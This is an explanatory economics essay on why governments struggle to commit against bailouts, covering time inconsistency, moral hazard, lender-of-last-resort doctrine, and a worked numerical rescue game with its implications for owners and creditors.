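# Time inconsistency, moral hazard and constructive ambiguity in bailout commitments

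## What a bailout commitment is and whom it is meant to influence

A bailout is public support that spares a failing firm, its owners or its creditors losses they would otherwise bear. A bailout commitment is an advance statement, in a law or a speech, of how far such support will go. US law, for example, insures a bank deposit only up to $250,000, so larger depositors could lose money if their bank fails. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023, the US finance ministry, central bank and deposit insurer announced within days that they would protect all its depositors in full (Treasury, Fed, and FDIC 2023).

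Economists divide such a failure into two periods. *Ex ante* means before the firm chooses its risk, which here is before the bank put its customers' money into long-term securities. *Ex post* means after trouble has arrived, when those securities had lost value and depositors were leaving. A government makes its commitment ex ante to influence the choices of firms and lenders. It has to honour the commitment ex post, when those choices have already been made and a rescue may look cheaper than a collapse. A policy that is best to announce but no longer best to carry out is *time-inconsistent*.

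Governments hope to prevent *moral hazard*, which means taking less care or more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. At the start of the nineteenth century, the British banker Henry Thornton warned that if the Bank of England relieved every distress that rash country banks brought on themselves, it "might encourage their improvidence", a passage cited in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort* (Goodhart, 1999). Senator Mike Crapo used the modern term at a 2023 hearing, where he said the precedent of guaranteeing all deposits concerned him (Fortune, 2023). After such a precedent, a start-up's treasurer has less reason to examine a bank's accounts before depositing the payroll there.

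A treasurer who checks a firm's risks and moves the money elsewhere is exercising *market discipline*, the pressure from lenders and investors who charge more or withdraw when a firm takes more risk. Interest rates show how strong this pressure is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Fannie Mae, a large American mortgage company, borrowed long-term at less than a tenth of a percentage point above the US Treasury's own rate. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas, 2024) reports that the gap had widened to two percentage points just before the company's rescue that year. For years lenders had charged Fannie Mae almost nothing for its risks because they expected the government to back its debts.

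That expectation was a *backstop*, a stated or merely expected public guarantee or support that limits losses if things go wrong. The term is broader than "bailout" because a backstop exists before anyone fails and may never pay out. The March 2023 package included both a bailout and a backstop. *Treasury, Federal Reserve, and FDIC Take Actions to Protect Bank Depositors* (Gutierrez, Greene and Williams, 2023) separates the payment of uninsured depositors at banks that had already failed from the offer of cash to banks that were still open.

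A government that wants people to believe it will hold back from a bailout can look for a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later choice or makes it less attractive. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a primer from an economics blog, gives the example of Homer's Odysseus, who knew that the sirens' song would tempt him off his ship and had his sailors bind him to the mast until they had sailed past. A finance minister has no such ready means of restraint, and most of the difficulty lies in finding one.

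### Owners, managers, creditors and customers

A government that bails out a firm may rescue some or all of its owners, managers, creditors and customers. Owners hold the shares and take losses first. Managers choose the risks and may lose their jobs. Creditors have lent the firm money, and customers depend on its services. At a bank, creditors and customers overlap because a deposit is a loan from the customer to the bank.

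The US authorities treated these groups differently in 2023. Depositors got all their money, shareholders and certain unsecured debtholders got no protection, and the senior managers lost their jobs. Asked about a bailout on the morning of the announcement, Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, recalled the investors and owners whom the government rescued in 2008. "We're not going to do that again," she said, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), and immediately added that she was concerned about depositors. She kept her word in the literal sense, since the owners got nothing. But the authorities protected deposits above the insurance limit, which about 85% of the bank's accounts exceeded, by the interviewer's figure.

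This distinction matters because a rescue and the expectation of one mostly benefit different people. Lucas examines who gains in each period. By the time a government announces a rescue, the shares have already lost most of their value, and the new claims the government takes in return for its help dilute what is left. The creditors gain because their claims recover. In 2008 the common shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost nearly everything, while the bondholders lost nothing. The plan to put public capital into the large American banks that autumn also mainly benefited creditors. Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift* estimates that it raised the value of the banks' financial claims by about $130 billion, most of which went to holders of debt.

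Before a crisis, the expectation of a rescue benefits the firm rather than its creditors. Creditors who expect a rescue accept a lower interest rate, and competition among them pushes the rate down until they are no better off than if they had lent elsewhere. If the firm faces little competition, the saving goes to its owners and sometimes to its managers and staff, but stiff competition passes much of it on to customers through lower prices. A government that wipes out the shareholders in every rescue can therefore still have subsidised them for years beforehand.

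A promise to impose losses on owners only partly discourages risk-taking. Owners who expect to lose everything in a failure have a reason for caution, as do managers who expect dismissal. But creditors who still expect to be paid have little reason to monitor the firm or charge it for extra risk, and cheap funding makes the risk more attractive. Customers who feel safe will likewise choose a provider on price and convenience. A commitment not to rescue is therefore aimed at creditors at least as much as at the people who run the firm, and it fails if creditors do not believe it.

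### Short of cash or short of assets

Public help does not always shift losses. A firm is *illiquid* when it cannot pay what falls due today, although its assets are worth more than its debts. It is *insolvent* when its assets are worth less than its debts. An illiquid firm can use a public loan to meet its immediate payments and later repay the loan with interest. If the firm is insolvent, somebody has to bear the loss, and a public loan that allows private creditors to be repaid moves that loss to the public.

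A *lender of last resort* is an authority, usually a central bank, that lends to troubled institutions when nobody else will. Its purpose is to help those that are illiquid. Goodhart gives an unusually pure case of illiquidity. On 20 November 1985, a computer fault at the Bank of New York, a leading dealer in US government bonds, blocked incoming payments for the bonds it sold while still letting it pay for those it bought. Nobody doubted that the bank was solvent, but the shortfall was too big for any single competitor to cover overnight. Arranging a joint loan would have taken time, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the money.

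Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, draw the line between the two conditions with a small model. A bank owes deposits *D* and holds cash *C* and loans *L*. Each dollar of loans will in time bring in *θ* dollars. The bank is insolvent if *C* + *θL* falls short of *D*, which is the same as

*θ* < (*D* − *C*) / *L*,

and in that case it fails whatever its depositors do. Suppose instead that *θ* is somewhat higher, but depositors all ask for their money at once and the cash runs out. An official receiver then takes over the bank, and the loans lose a fraction *ρ* of their value, because they are worth more in the hands of the banker who made them. To be safe even from a run, the bank needs

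*θ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / ((1 − *ρ*)*L*),

which is a higher bar. Between the two thresholds a bank survives if its depositors stay calm and fails if they panic. A lender of last resort can save such a bank and expect repayment. Below the lower threshold, lending only postpones the loss.

We can estimate how often failing banks fall in the middle band from Correia and colleagues' study of American national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934, nearly all of them before federal deposit insurance. Receivers collected enough from the assets to cover 75% of the debts on average, and 72% at banks that had lost more than 7.5% of their deposits just before failing. Runs on solvent banks account for 8% of the failures before deposit insurance if failure itself destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed a fifth of a bank's value. Most of these banks needed more than cash. However, the sample excludes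 sound banks that survived runs with help from their neighbours or shareholders. It covers only banks for which private help had already run out, which are also the firms that come to the government.

Receivers took years to collect those sums, but an authority facing a run may have only a weekend. The first of Goodhart's myths is that a central bank can generally tell illiquidity from insolvency. Modern banks lend to one another every day, so a bank with good security can nearly always raise cash in the market. A bank that turns to the central bank has usually run short of good security and cannot borrow from other banks without it, which already suggests doubts about its solvency. The central bank cannot settle those doubts in the time it has. Prices swing or vanish in a panic, and the panic can make a firm insolvent, perhaps only temporarily, when it would be viable in normal times. Silicon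 Valley Bank suffered a run and had also made large losses on its securities, and working out how much each contributed to its failure would have taken more than a weekend.

### Bagehot's rule

*Lombard Street*, Bagehot's 1873 book on the London money market, is the classic guide to last-resort lending. Bagehot argued that in a panic the Bank of England should lend freely, against good security, at a high rate of interest. The high rate, a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", protects the reserve by deterring people who want to borrow merely as a precaution. The Bank must lend freely because news that it had refused somebody with good security would spread within the hour and deepen the alarm. It should judge security by what lenders accept in ordinary times, since in a panic almost nothing looks good.

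Later writers often take Bagehot to mean that the central bank should lend to solvent firms and refuse insolvent ones. Goodhart disputes this. Bagehot's test applied to the security rather than the borrower's balance sheet. Most lending in his day was done by buying bills of exchange, which are merchants' written promises to pay on a set date. If the merchant behind a bill was sound, the Bank of England got its money back even when the firm that had sold it the bill failed. The Bank therefore did not have to judge whether the firm was solvent, which it had no means of doing. The rule is less helpful when a firm has already pledged its good security elsewhere, as firms that turn to a central bank now tend to have done.

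Many accounts treat Bagehot's high rate as a "penalty" rate, above the current market rate. Goodhart searched *Lombard Street* for such a rule and did not find one; Bagehot already considered 6 or 7% very high. In *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, Goodhart and Lastra argue that strict penalties can make last-resort lending unworkable. They would apply penalties, and publish the borrowing, only after the support has been in place for a time.

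Bagehot also wanted the policy known in advance. He wrote that the public had a right to know whether the Bank accepted the duty, because uncertainty about its conduct made panics worse. Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank, disagreed, calling it a "most mischievous doctrine" that the Bank should keep money ready for bankers who had made their own assets unavailable. Both arguments have merit because an authority would like sound banks to count on its help and reckless ones to count on failure. It cannot tell them apart in time, so a promise made to the first group will also reach the second. One response is *constructive ambiguity*, in which the authority deliberately leaves unclear whether, when and on what terms it will rescue a bank.

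### Stated and unstated guarantees

An explicit guarantee is written into a law or a contract. The authority giving it can cap it, charge for it and attach conditions. In US deposit insurance, for example, banks pay premiums and cover stops at $250,000. Lucas does not count a payout as a bailout if the premium matches the risk, because the beneficiaries have paid for their protection. In practice the price is often too low. US deposit insurance premiums do not fully reflect each bank's risk, and before 2008 the government sold mortgage guarantees at subsidised rates.

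Lucas also leaves out rescues whose full cost the government can credibly recover from the industry afterwards. That would help the authorities' case for 2023, since the U.S. Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2023) of a meeting held that day stated that taxpayers would bear none of the losses. Recovering the cost matters for a government's budget but does much less for incentives. The large depositors still escaped a loss, and when surviving banks cover the cost, they are paying for risks that another bank took.

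An implicit guarantee exists only in expectations. Before 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had no stated public protection beyond a line of credit at the Treasury, yet investors treated their debt as if the government had guaranteed it. Nobody had capped this protection or charged a premium for it, and its cost was easy to overlook. In 2006, Lucas and a co-author estimated that the guarantee would cost the government about $8 billion over ten years. At the time of the rescue, the estimate was $311 billion. Losses were worse than the companies' share prices had suggested, but much of the gap arose because the earlier estimate multiplied a large loss by the small probability of a crisis, and by the time of the rescue the crisis had begun.

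The line between implicit and explicit guarantees can blur. In May 2025 President Trump wrote that the government would "keep its implicit GUARANTEES" of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac even if it sold their shares to the public (Bloomberg Government, *Fannie, Freddie to Keep US Guarantee If Taken Public, Trump Says*, 2025). A guarantee is hardly implicit once a president announces it, though his social media post set no fee or limit.

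People can also keep expecting a rescue when the law restricts it. In 1844 Parliament passed an Act limiting the banknotes that the Bank of England could issue, which in principle was a commitment device. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government gave the Bank permission to exceed the limit so that it could keep lending. Bagehot wrote in 1873 that the world "confidently expects and relies" that the government will suspend the Act again in the next panic.

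## Why authorities break a promise not to rescue

Each suspension of the 1844 limit made sense at the time, even though it taught bankers to expect the next one. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a series of decisions can produce a worse result than a fixed rule, even when each decision is the best available at the time.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses stand on the plain, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. If people knew that the government would never build these defenses, they would live elsewhere. But they know it will protect any houses they build, so they build them, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Nobody is foolish or dishonest, since the settlers forecast correctly and the government helps people in real danger. A law against building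 on the plain would have prevented this outcome.

Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone copy it, but few people want governments to cancel patents on useful inventions, because inventors would then stop inventing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) works through another case, taxes on savings. A government that needs money can tax away all the income from capital, since the savings already exist and cannot shrink in response. Savers who foresee this save nothing, and the government has to raise all the money by taxing wages.

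Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice in every period, given what people have already done and given that later governments will choose in the same way. The best policy overall is usually not consistent, and with two periods the difference comes down to a single term. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for what people do in each period, *π*₂ for the policy in the second, and *S* for the welfare of society. A government that waits until the second period will choose the *π*₂ at which a small change brings no further gain:

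(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0.

This sum adds the policy's effect through people's behaviour in the second period to its direct effect. A government that could fix *π*₂ in advance would set a longer sum to zero:

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ + (∂*x*₁/∂*π*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

The added term measures how the expected policy changes what people do in the first period, and how much that change affects welfare. On the flood plain, it is the harm from the extra houses that people build because they expect levees. By the second period the houses are built and the government can no longer influence *x*₁, so it leaves the term out. Waiting is harmless only if expectations don't affect earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour doesn't affect welfare.

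Kydland and Prescott reach such results without assuming a selfish or short-sighted government. Their policymakers share society's goals, know what their policies will do and weigh the entire future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. It arises because there is no way to make next year's minister take account of how next year's policy affects decisions this year. An engineer who controls a river does not face this problem, because the river does not respond to expected future policy as people do. The problem arises as soon as people can predict policy to some extent.

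### The rescue game

A bailout has the same structure as the flood plain case. Suppose an authority announces that it will never rescue a certain firm, and the firm's owners then choose between two plans. The safe plan succeeds with probability 0.95 and pays them 10 (in billions of dollars, say) if it succeeds. The risky plan succeeds with probability 0.80 and pays them 11. If the plan fails, the authority decides whether to rescue the firm. Letting it collapse costs society 30 and leaves the owners with nothing. A rescue costs society 10 and leaves the owners with 8, which is their *retained value*, written *R*. Both costs to society are net, so they already account for what the owners keep.

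We can predict the outcome by working back from the last decision. If the firm has failed, the authority saves 20 by rescuing it, whatever it announced and whichever plan the owners chose. The owners therefore expect a certain rescue, which makes the safe plan worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 9.9 to them and the risky plan 0.80 × 11 + 0.20 × 8 = 10.4, so they choose the risky plan regardless of the announcement.

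Owners who believed the announcement would choose the safe plan, because its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, compared with 0.80 × 11 = 8.8 for the risky plan. Society's expected cost would then be 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. If owners expected a rescue, it would be 0.20 × 10 = 2.0. A rescue reduces the cost of each failure from 30 to 10, but owners who expect one choose the risky plan, which fails four times as often.

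| | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Value to owners, no rescue | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Value to owners, certain rescue | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Expected cost to society, no rescue | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Expected cost to society, certain rescue | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Society's cost is lowest, at 0.5, if the owners choose the safe plan and the authority rescues them anyway. This would require the owners to keep believing a promise that the authority always breaks. The cost is highest, at 6.0, if the authority keeps its promise but the owners do not believe it will. An authority that wants to prove it will refuse a rescue may first have to incur that cost.

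Under either plan, a rescue costs society less than a collapse, so a promise not to rescue would only do harm if the owners chose the same plan regardless. The case for the promise therefore rests entirely on its effect on the owners' choice, and that effect drops out of Kydland and Prescott's condition once the owners have chosen. The prospect of a rescue can change their choice even if the rescue is not certain, as long as it is likely enough.

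An authority might still refuse a rescue to protect its reputation. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, later economists found that when policymakers face the same temptation repeatedly, concern for reputation can sometimes sustain a promise of low inflation without a binding rule. In the rescue game, suppose the owners choose a plan every year and believe the promise until the authority first breaks it. A refusal costs an extra 20 today. Keeping the owners' trust saves 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 in each later year, so the refusal takes forty years to pay for itself, even if the authority weighs future costs the same as present ones.

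An authority that oversees a hundred such firms has more reason to refuse a rescue. Refusing one firm then protects a saving of 50 a year, which covers the cost of the refusal within five months. But if all hundred firms fail together, refusing them all costs an extra 2,000, which again takes forty years to recover. Reputation can support a refusal to rescue one small firm among many. It is a much weaker reason to refuse when there are few firms or when a crisis hits all of them at once, which is when governments most often face the decision.

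Kydland and Prescott also saw merit in laws that delay when a decision takes effect, as many constitutions do for amendments. Such a delay would stop a rescue that has to happen over a weekend. It would also block help in an emergency that nobody had foreseen when the law passed.

### Why a benevolent government upsets efficient contracts

The example takes the cost of a collapse as given. It doesn't explain why private lenders would let failures become so wasteful when they could forgive part of the debt and keep the firm going. Chari and Kehoe (2009), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation*, explain this with a model in which a costly bankruptcy is part of a good contract because the fear of it makes managers work.

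Lenders in the model put up the money, and managers put in effort that the lenders cannot observe. More effort makes a good result more likely. Managers have no wealth of their own, so lenders cannot fine them for a bad result and can at worst pay them nothing. Lenders could instead offer a reward for success large enough to give managers the full benefit of their effort. But when a bad result returns less than the lenders put in, they cannot afford that reward and still get their money back. They therefore add a threat. After a sufficiently bad result the firm goes bankrupt, and the manager loses the job and some reputation with it. A manager will then work up to the point where

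*p*′(*a*) × (*c* + *B* × *G*) = 1.

Here *p*′(*a*) is the amount by which a little more effort raises the chance of a good result, *c* is the manager's pay after a good result, *B* is the manager's personal cost of bankruptcy, and *G* is the chance of bankruptcy after a bad result. The 1 on the right is the cost of a unit of effort. A higher *G* lets lenders obtain the same effort for less pay. In the extreme case, the threat of bankruptcy induces enough effort that managers always succeed, so no firm goes bankrupt and the threat imposes no cost.

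Bankruptcy is wasteful because the firm's capital passes to people who use it less well. By then the manager's effort is in the past and the waste can't affect it, so the lenders and the manager would all gain by renegotiating the contract and keeping the firm running. If managers expected that, they would work less, so private parties have a time-inconsistency problem of their own. In Chari and Kehoe's model, reputation solves this problem if people care enough about the future. Future lenders expect a manager who renegotiates once to do so every time, so that manager never again gets the better terms that a credible threat of bankruptcy makes possible. People therefore stick to their contracts, and the market reaches an efficient outcome that includes some bankruptcies.

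Chari and Kehoe then add a government that wants only to maximize total consumption. It can tax successful firms and give the money to failing ones, although some of the revenue is lost in collection. It decides after managers have chosen their effort, so, like a lender, it considers only the waste from bankruptcy. It is also more tempted than any lender to prevent bankruptcies, because the more capital bankrupt firms release, the less each unit is worth to the people who take it over. Economists call a forced sale that drives down prices a *fire sale*. A lender deciding about one firm takes the price as given, because one firm hardly affects it. The government decides about all firms at once, so it takes into account that fewer bankruptcies will raise the value of the capital that others are still selling.

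The government would therefore override a contract that lenders and managers would only just honour. Chari and Kehoe prove that if people discount the future too heavily for reputation to secure the best private contracts, the government will bail firms out, and welfare will be lower than if it could not. In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2016), which presents a later version of the model, they conclude that bailouts create inefficiency in markets that had none. They consider a promise to stand aside unrealistic and propose regulating firms beforehand.

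The argument is strongest where a firm fails because of what its manager did or failed to do. When a run bankrupts a solvent bank, the managers may have worked as hard as anyone could ask, so preventing the bankruptcy does less damage to incentives. Correia and colleagues estimate that such runs explain only a minority of American bank failures before deposit insurance. An authority that cannot tell the two cases apart in time will rescue some firms whose managers needed the threat of bankruptcy.

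The fire sale also helps explain the large gap between 30 and 10 in the example. A private lender who forgives a debt looks at what that one firm will repay, whereas the 30 includes losses at other firms whose assets fall in price. The authority is right to count those losses, but doing so makes its promise to let the firm fail even harder to believe.

### Samaritans and soft budgets

This reasoning also applies beyond banks and other firms. Buchanan applied similar reasoning to charity in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted 2025). A Samaritan gives money to someone in need, hoping that he will then find work, but he takes the money and does not work. If she refused to give again, he would find work, but she would have to watch him go hungry in the meantime. She therefore gives again, which leaves him with no reason to work.

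A 2021 article in the economics publication ProMarket traced Buchanan's argument and stressed that he was at least as interested in the Samaritan as in the recipient, which later writers tend to forget. He thought she could escape the dilemma through what he called strategic courage, accepting pain now for better behaviour later. She could also follow an ethic of responsibility and help only those who make an effort, however much a refusal hurts. Buchanan feared that modern people had become too "soft" for either, and he looked to institutions such as constitutional rules to make up for the lack of courage.

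*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds a problem with his remedy. In a formal version of the game, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to hold firm, even though altruism might seem to give them more reason to care about the recipient's long-run good. Likewise, the more harm the authority in the rescue game sees in a collapse, the less anyone will believe that it would allow one. An authority indifferent to that harm could make the promise and keep it.

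Money and Banking gives a harsher example, kidnapping. A large ransom may bring one group of hostages home, but larger ransoms also encourage more kidnappings. A government may therefore do better in the long run by limiting what its own negotiators can offer.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai found the pattern in state-owned factories in the socialist economy he studied in the 1970s. Firms that lost money rarely closed because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. Kornai said that such firms had a *soft budget constraint*, since they could overspend and still expect the state to cover the difference. Their managers were less careful about costs and asked for more materials and investment than they could use well.

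Kornai attributed much of this to the state's paternal attitude towards its firms. In the 1990s the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that the inability to commit can produce a soft budget constraint without any such attitude. A lender who has put money into a poor project cannot recover it by stopping the work, so the lender compares only the next loan with what the finished project will repay. Finishing the project can therefore be worthwhile even if it should never have been started. Borrowers who know this will propose poor projects.

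Fear of a general collapse makes governments more likely to rescue banks, but a government can also be unable to refuse a much smaller firm. The factories Kornai described did not threaten the whole economy, but closing them only had to look worse at the time than paying one more subsidy.

### Political motives

So far we have assumed that the authority wants only to keep society's costs down. The people who decide on rescues also have careers, voters and friends to consider, and most of these give them more reason to rescue.

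A short term of office weakens the case for refusing a rescue. In the example, a refusal costs an extra 20 today and saves 0.5 in each later year, so a minister who expects four more years in the job and cares only about those years weighs a benefit of 2 against a cost of 20. The harm from a refusal is also easier to see than the harm from a rescue. When a factory or a bank closes, the people who lose their jobs know they were harmed and whom to blame. The cost of a rescue is spread over all taxpayers, and nobody can identify the later failures that a refusal would have prevented.

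The timing of bank closures suggests that politicians do think this way. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years, and governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one, even after controlling for the state of the economy and of the bank. In the United States, Liu and Ngo (2014) found that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election for governor, the date of which does not depend on the bank's condition. The effect was twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, as one would expect if politicians need power to delay a closure.

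These figures measure delay, and a bank that stays open until after the vote may not have received any money. Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, take the emerging-market result to mean that governments also put off bailouts, because rescuing a bank just before an election loses votes too. Public anger at bailouts gives a minister some reason to refuse one. But if governments mainly respond to that anger by waiting a few months, it does little to make creditors expect a loss.

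Faccio and colleagues identified 450 companies in 35 countries that had a political connection at the start of 1997, meaning that a top officer or large shareholder was a head of state, a minister or a member of parliament, or had close ties to one. They paired each with an unconnected company of similar size, usually in the same country and industry, and searched news reports for bailouts over the next six years. The connected companies were significantly more likely to be bailed out. Among the companies that were bailed out, the connected ones were performing worse than the unconnected ones at the time of the bailout and over the following two years. This is evidence against the idea that governments simply save the firms with the best prospects.

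The connected companies also carried more debt, averaging 28% of their assets against 25% for the companies they were paired with. Faccio and colleagues think lenders were more generous because they expected a bailout, although they cannot rule out political pressure on the lenders. The matching was imperfect because the connected companies were somewhat larger. But long-standing connections were as strongly associated with bailouts as recent ones, so it is unlikely that troubled firms simply sought political connections to get rescued.

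Firms can also pay for influence. Spending on federal lobbying in the United States rose from $2.7 billion in 2000 to $4.4 billion in 2024, according to Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) in *Politics and Finance*. Their review of the research lists bailouts among the benefits that connected firms obtain, along with public contracts, cheaper debt and lighter enforcement. It also finds that few studies have shown that contributions or connections change how legislators vote. Firms may exert their influence earlier, while officials are still drafting a bill or deciding which firms a programme will cover.

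### What a device can change

Political motives change the payoffs for the person who decides. A collapse that costs society 30 may lose a minister an election, while the 10 for a rescue comes out of somebody else's budget. A commitment device has to change the decision-maker's payoffs or the owners', and the example has four quantities it could alter to do so.

One way to make the promise credible is to raise the authority's cost of rescuing. That cost is 10 in this example, and the authority would refuse only if it rose above 30. A commitment device could penalise the officials who approve a rescue, for example by requiring a public vote or the loss of their posts, without wasting public money or raising the cost to society.

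The cost of letting the firm fail also matters. If it fell from 30 to below 10, the authority would prefer to let the firm fail and would not need to promise it. The owners would foresee this and choose the safe plan, and the expected cost to society would be less than 0.5. Lowering the cost of failure requires a way to keep the firm's essential services running without the firm.

A device can also reduce what the owners keep. If *R* fell from 8 to zero, the safe plan would be worth 9.5 to them and the risky plan 8.8, even if a rescue were certain. The authority could then rescue the firm whenever it failed, at an expected cost of 0.5, compared with 1.5 under a promise not to rescue that everybody believes. This changes only the owners' incentives, so creditors would be as willing to lend cheaply as before.

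The last quantity is the risk choice, which the authority can control by forbidding the risky plan. Such a rule is like a law against building on the flood plain. It also lowers the expected cost to 0.5, whether or not anyone believes a promise. But the authority must be able to recognise a risky plan before it fails, and must be willing to enforce the rule in good years, when the risky plan pays 11.

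## How an expected rescue changes the risks firms take

Owners in the rescue game choose the risky plan if they are certain of a rescue and the safe plan if they are certain of a refusal. Real owners are rarely certain of either, so it matters how likely a rescue has to be before they choose the risky plan.

Let *p* be the probability, as the owners see it, that the authority will rescue the firm if it fails. The safe plan fails one time in twenty, and a failure is worth *pR* to the owners on average, so the plan as a whole is worth 9.5 + 0.05*pR*. The risky plan fails one time in five and is worth 8.8 + 0.20*pR*. Owners prefer the risky plan once 0.15*pR* exceeds 0.7. More generally, let *V*₁ and *q*₁ be the safe plan's expected payoff without a rescue and its probability of success, and let *V*₂ and *q*₂ be the same quantities for the risky plan. The owners change plans when *p* rises above

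*p*∗ = (*V*₁ − *V*₂) / (*R* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)) = 0.7 / (8 × 0.15) ≈ 0.58.

The numerator is what the risky plan costs the owners on average if nobody will rescue them. The denominator is what the owners would gain from the risky plan's extra failures if every one led to a rescue. The safe plan's failure rate cancels out because the owners would collect rescue money for those failures under either plan.

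The owners stay with the safe plan as long as the product of *p* and *R* is below about 4.67. If a rescue left them with 6 instead of 8, they would take the risk only if they thought a rescue at least 78% likely. If it left them with less than 4.67, they would choose the safe plan even if a rescue were certain. For example, if they were sure of a rescue that left them with 4, they would value the safe plan at 9.7 and the risky plan at 9.6. A promise to leave owners with little is also easier to believe than a promise to refuse a rescue, since the authority usually loses little by taking the shares once it has decided to step in.

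Because the owners have only two plans to choose from, they switch to the safer one when *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.5 but do not change plans when it falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Most firms can adjust their risks by degrees. In Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (2014), a bank decides how much effort to spend on checking its borrowers, and any change in the chance of a rescue alters that effort a little. A small reduction in *p* would then reduce risk-taking somewhat from any starting point, but only a *p* of zero would completely remove the effect of an expected rescue.

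### Lenders who stop charging for risk

A rescue that leaves the owners with nothing can still protect the firm's lenders. Suppose lenders can earn 4% on government bonds and would lose their entire one-year loan if the firm failed. To earn the same average return from the firm, they need a repayment per dollar lent of 1.04 divided by the probability that the firm succeeds. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016) apply this rule to bank debt in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*. Lenders would therefore charge about 9.5% interest for the safe plan (1.04 / 0.95) and 30% for the risky plan (1.04 / 0.80). If they were sure of a rescue, they would charge 4% for both.

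Suppose that the firm in the example has borrowed 10, that its owners' payoffs of 10 and 11 are what remains after paying 4% interest, and that the owners expect to lose everything if the firm fails. Unprotected lenders who can see which plan the firm follows would collect another 0.55 in interest if the safe plan succeeds and another 2.6 if the risky plan does. The safe plan is then worth 8.98 to the owners and the risky plan 6.72, a difference of 2.26. If the lenders expect a rescue, the difference shrinks to 0.7. The owners still choose the safe plan, but it no longer gets them a lower interest rate.

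This kind of discipline depends on lenders who can see the risk and adjust their rates when it changes. Cordella and colleagues model a bank where only some lenders can do this and the rest guess how the bank will behave. Even if they guess correctly, the bank pays them nothing more for taking extra risk once they have set the rate. If lenders in the example cannot see the plan and charge 9.5% because they expect the safe one, a successful firm pays the extra 0.55 under either plan. The safe plan succeeds more often, so the firm pays this charge more often under it, and the plan's lead falls to 0.62. A guarantee would remove the charge and bring the lead back to 0.70.

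| Lenders to the firm | Lead of the safe plan, if owners keep nothing in a failure |
|---|---|
| Unprotected, can see the plan | 2.26 |
| Unprotected, cannot see the plan | 0.62 |
| Certain of a rescue | 0.70 |

Protecting lenders who monitor a firm does a lot of harm, but protecting lenders who don't can even help slightly, because the firm then pays less interest and so has more to lose by failing. Cordella and colleagues reach the same conclusion for banks in general. They find that a guarantee increases risk only if a large enough share of creditors could observe the bank's risk and charge for it. They also find that insuring owners and managers always makes them less careful, because they control the risk.

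The helpful case also assumes that someone else limits how much the bank can borrow. A bank that chooses its own mix of debt and shareholders' money normally has a reason to use plenty of shareholders' money, because lenders take it as a sign of caution and charge less interest. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge little interest anyway, so the bank replaces shareholders' money with debt. Cordella and colleagues show that when the bank chooses its own mix, guarantees in their model always lead to more debt and more risk.

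Leaving the owners with nothing in a rescue may not deter them from taking risks if the firm can borrow more. Suppose it can borrow another 10 at 4% to buy assets that become worthless if the firm fails. In a good year, the assets earn 6% under the safe plan and 16% under the risky plan. Both purchases are wasteful because, after counting failures, they return less on average than government bonds. No lender who understood the risk would finance them at a rate the firm could afford. But the owners gain 0.2 in a good year under the safe plan and 1.2 under the risky plan, while the extra losses fall on whoever pays for the rescue. The safe plan is now worth 9.69 to the owners and the risky plan 9.76, so they choose the risky plan even though they expect to lose everything if it fails.

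This weakens the case for relying on *R* alone. An authority that takes the owners' shares but always pays the creditors also has to limit the firm's debt, because the lenders will not.

### When a promised rescue makes a firm more careful

Firms can also fail for reasons unrelated to their own choices. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999 working paper, published in a journal in 2003) considers a central bank that commits in advance to rescue banks after an event such as a severe economic downturn. It finds that this promise makes banks safer, because what the paper calls a *value effect* outweighs the usual moral hazard. Protection from outside shocks makes a bank's future more valuable, so its owners take more care not to lose it through their own mistakes.

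Adding a year to the example shows the value effect. Suppose a firm whose plan succeeds this year operates for one more year, in which a recession will ruin it with probability 0.2 whatever its owners do. Without a rescue, the second year is worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 to the owners. The safe plan is 15 percentage points more likely to get the firm to the second year, so its lead this year is 0.7 + 0.15 × 7.6 = 1.84. If the authority promises to rescue the firm only if a recession ruins it, the second year is worth 7.6 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.2, and the safe plan's lead rises to 0.7 + 0.15 × 9.2 = 2.08.

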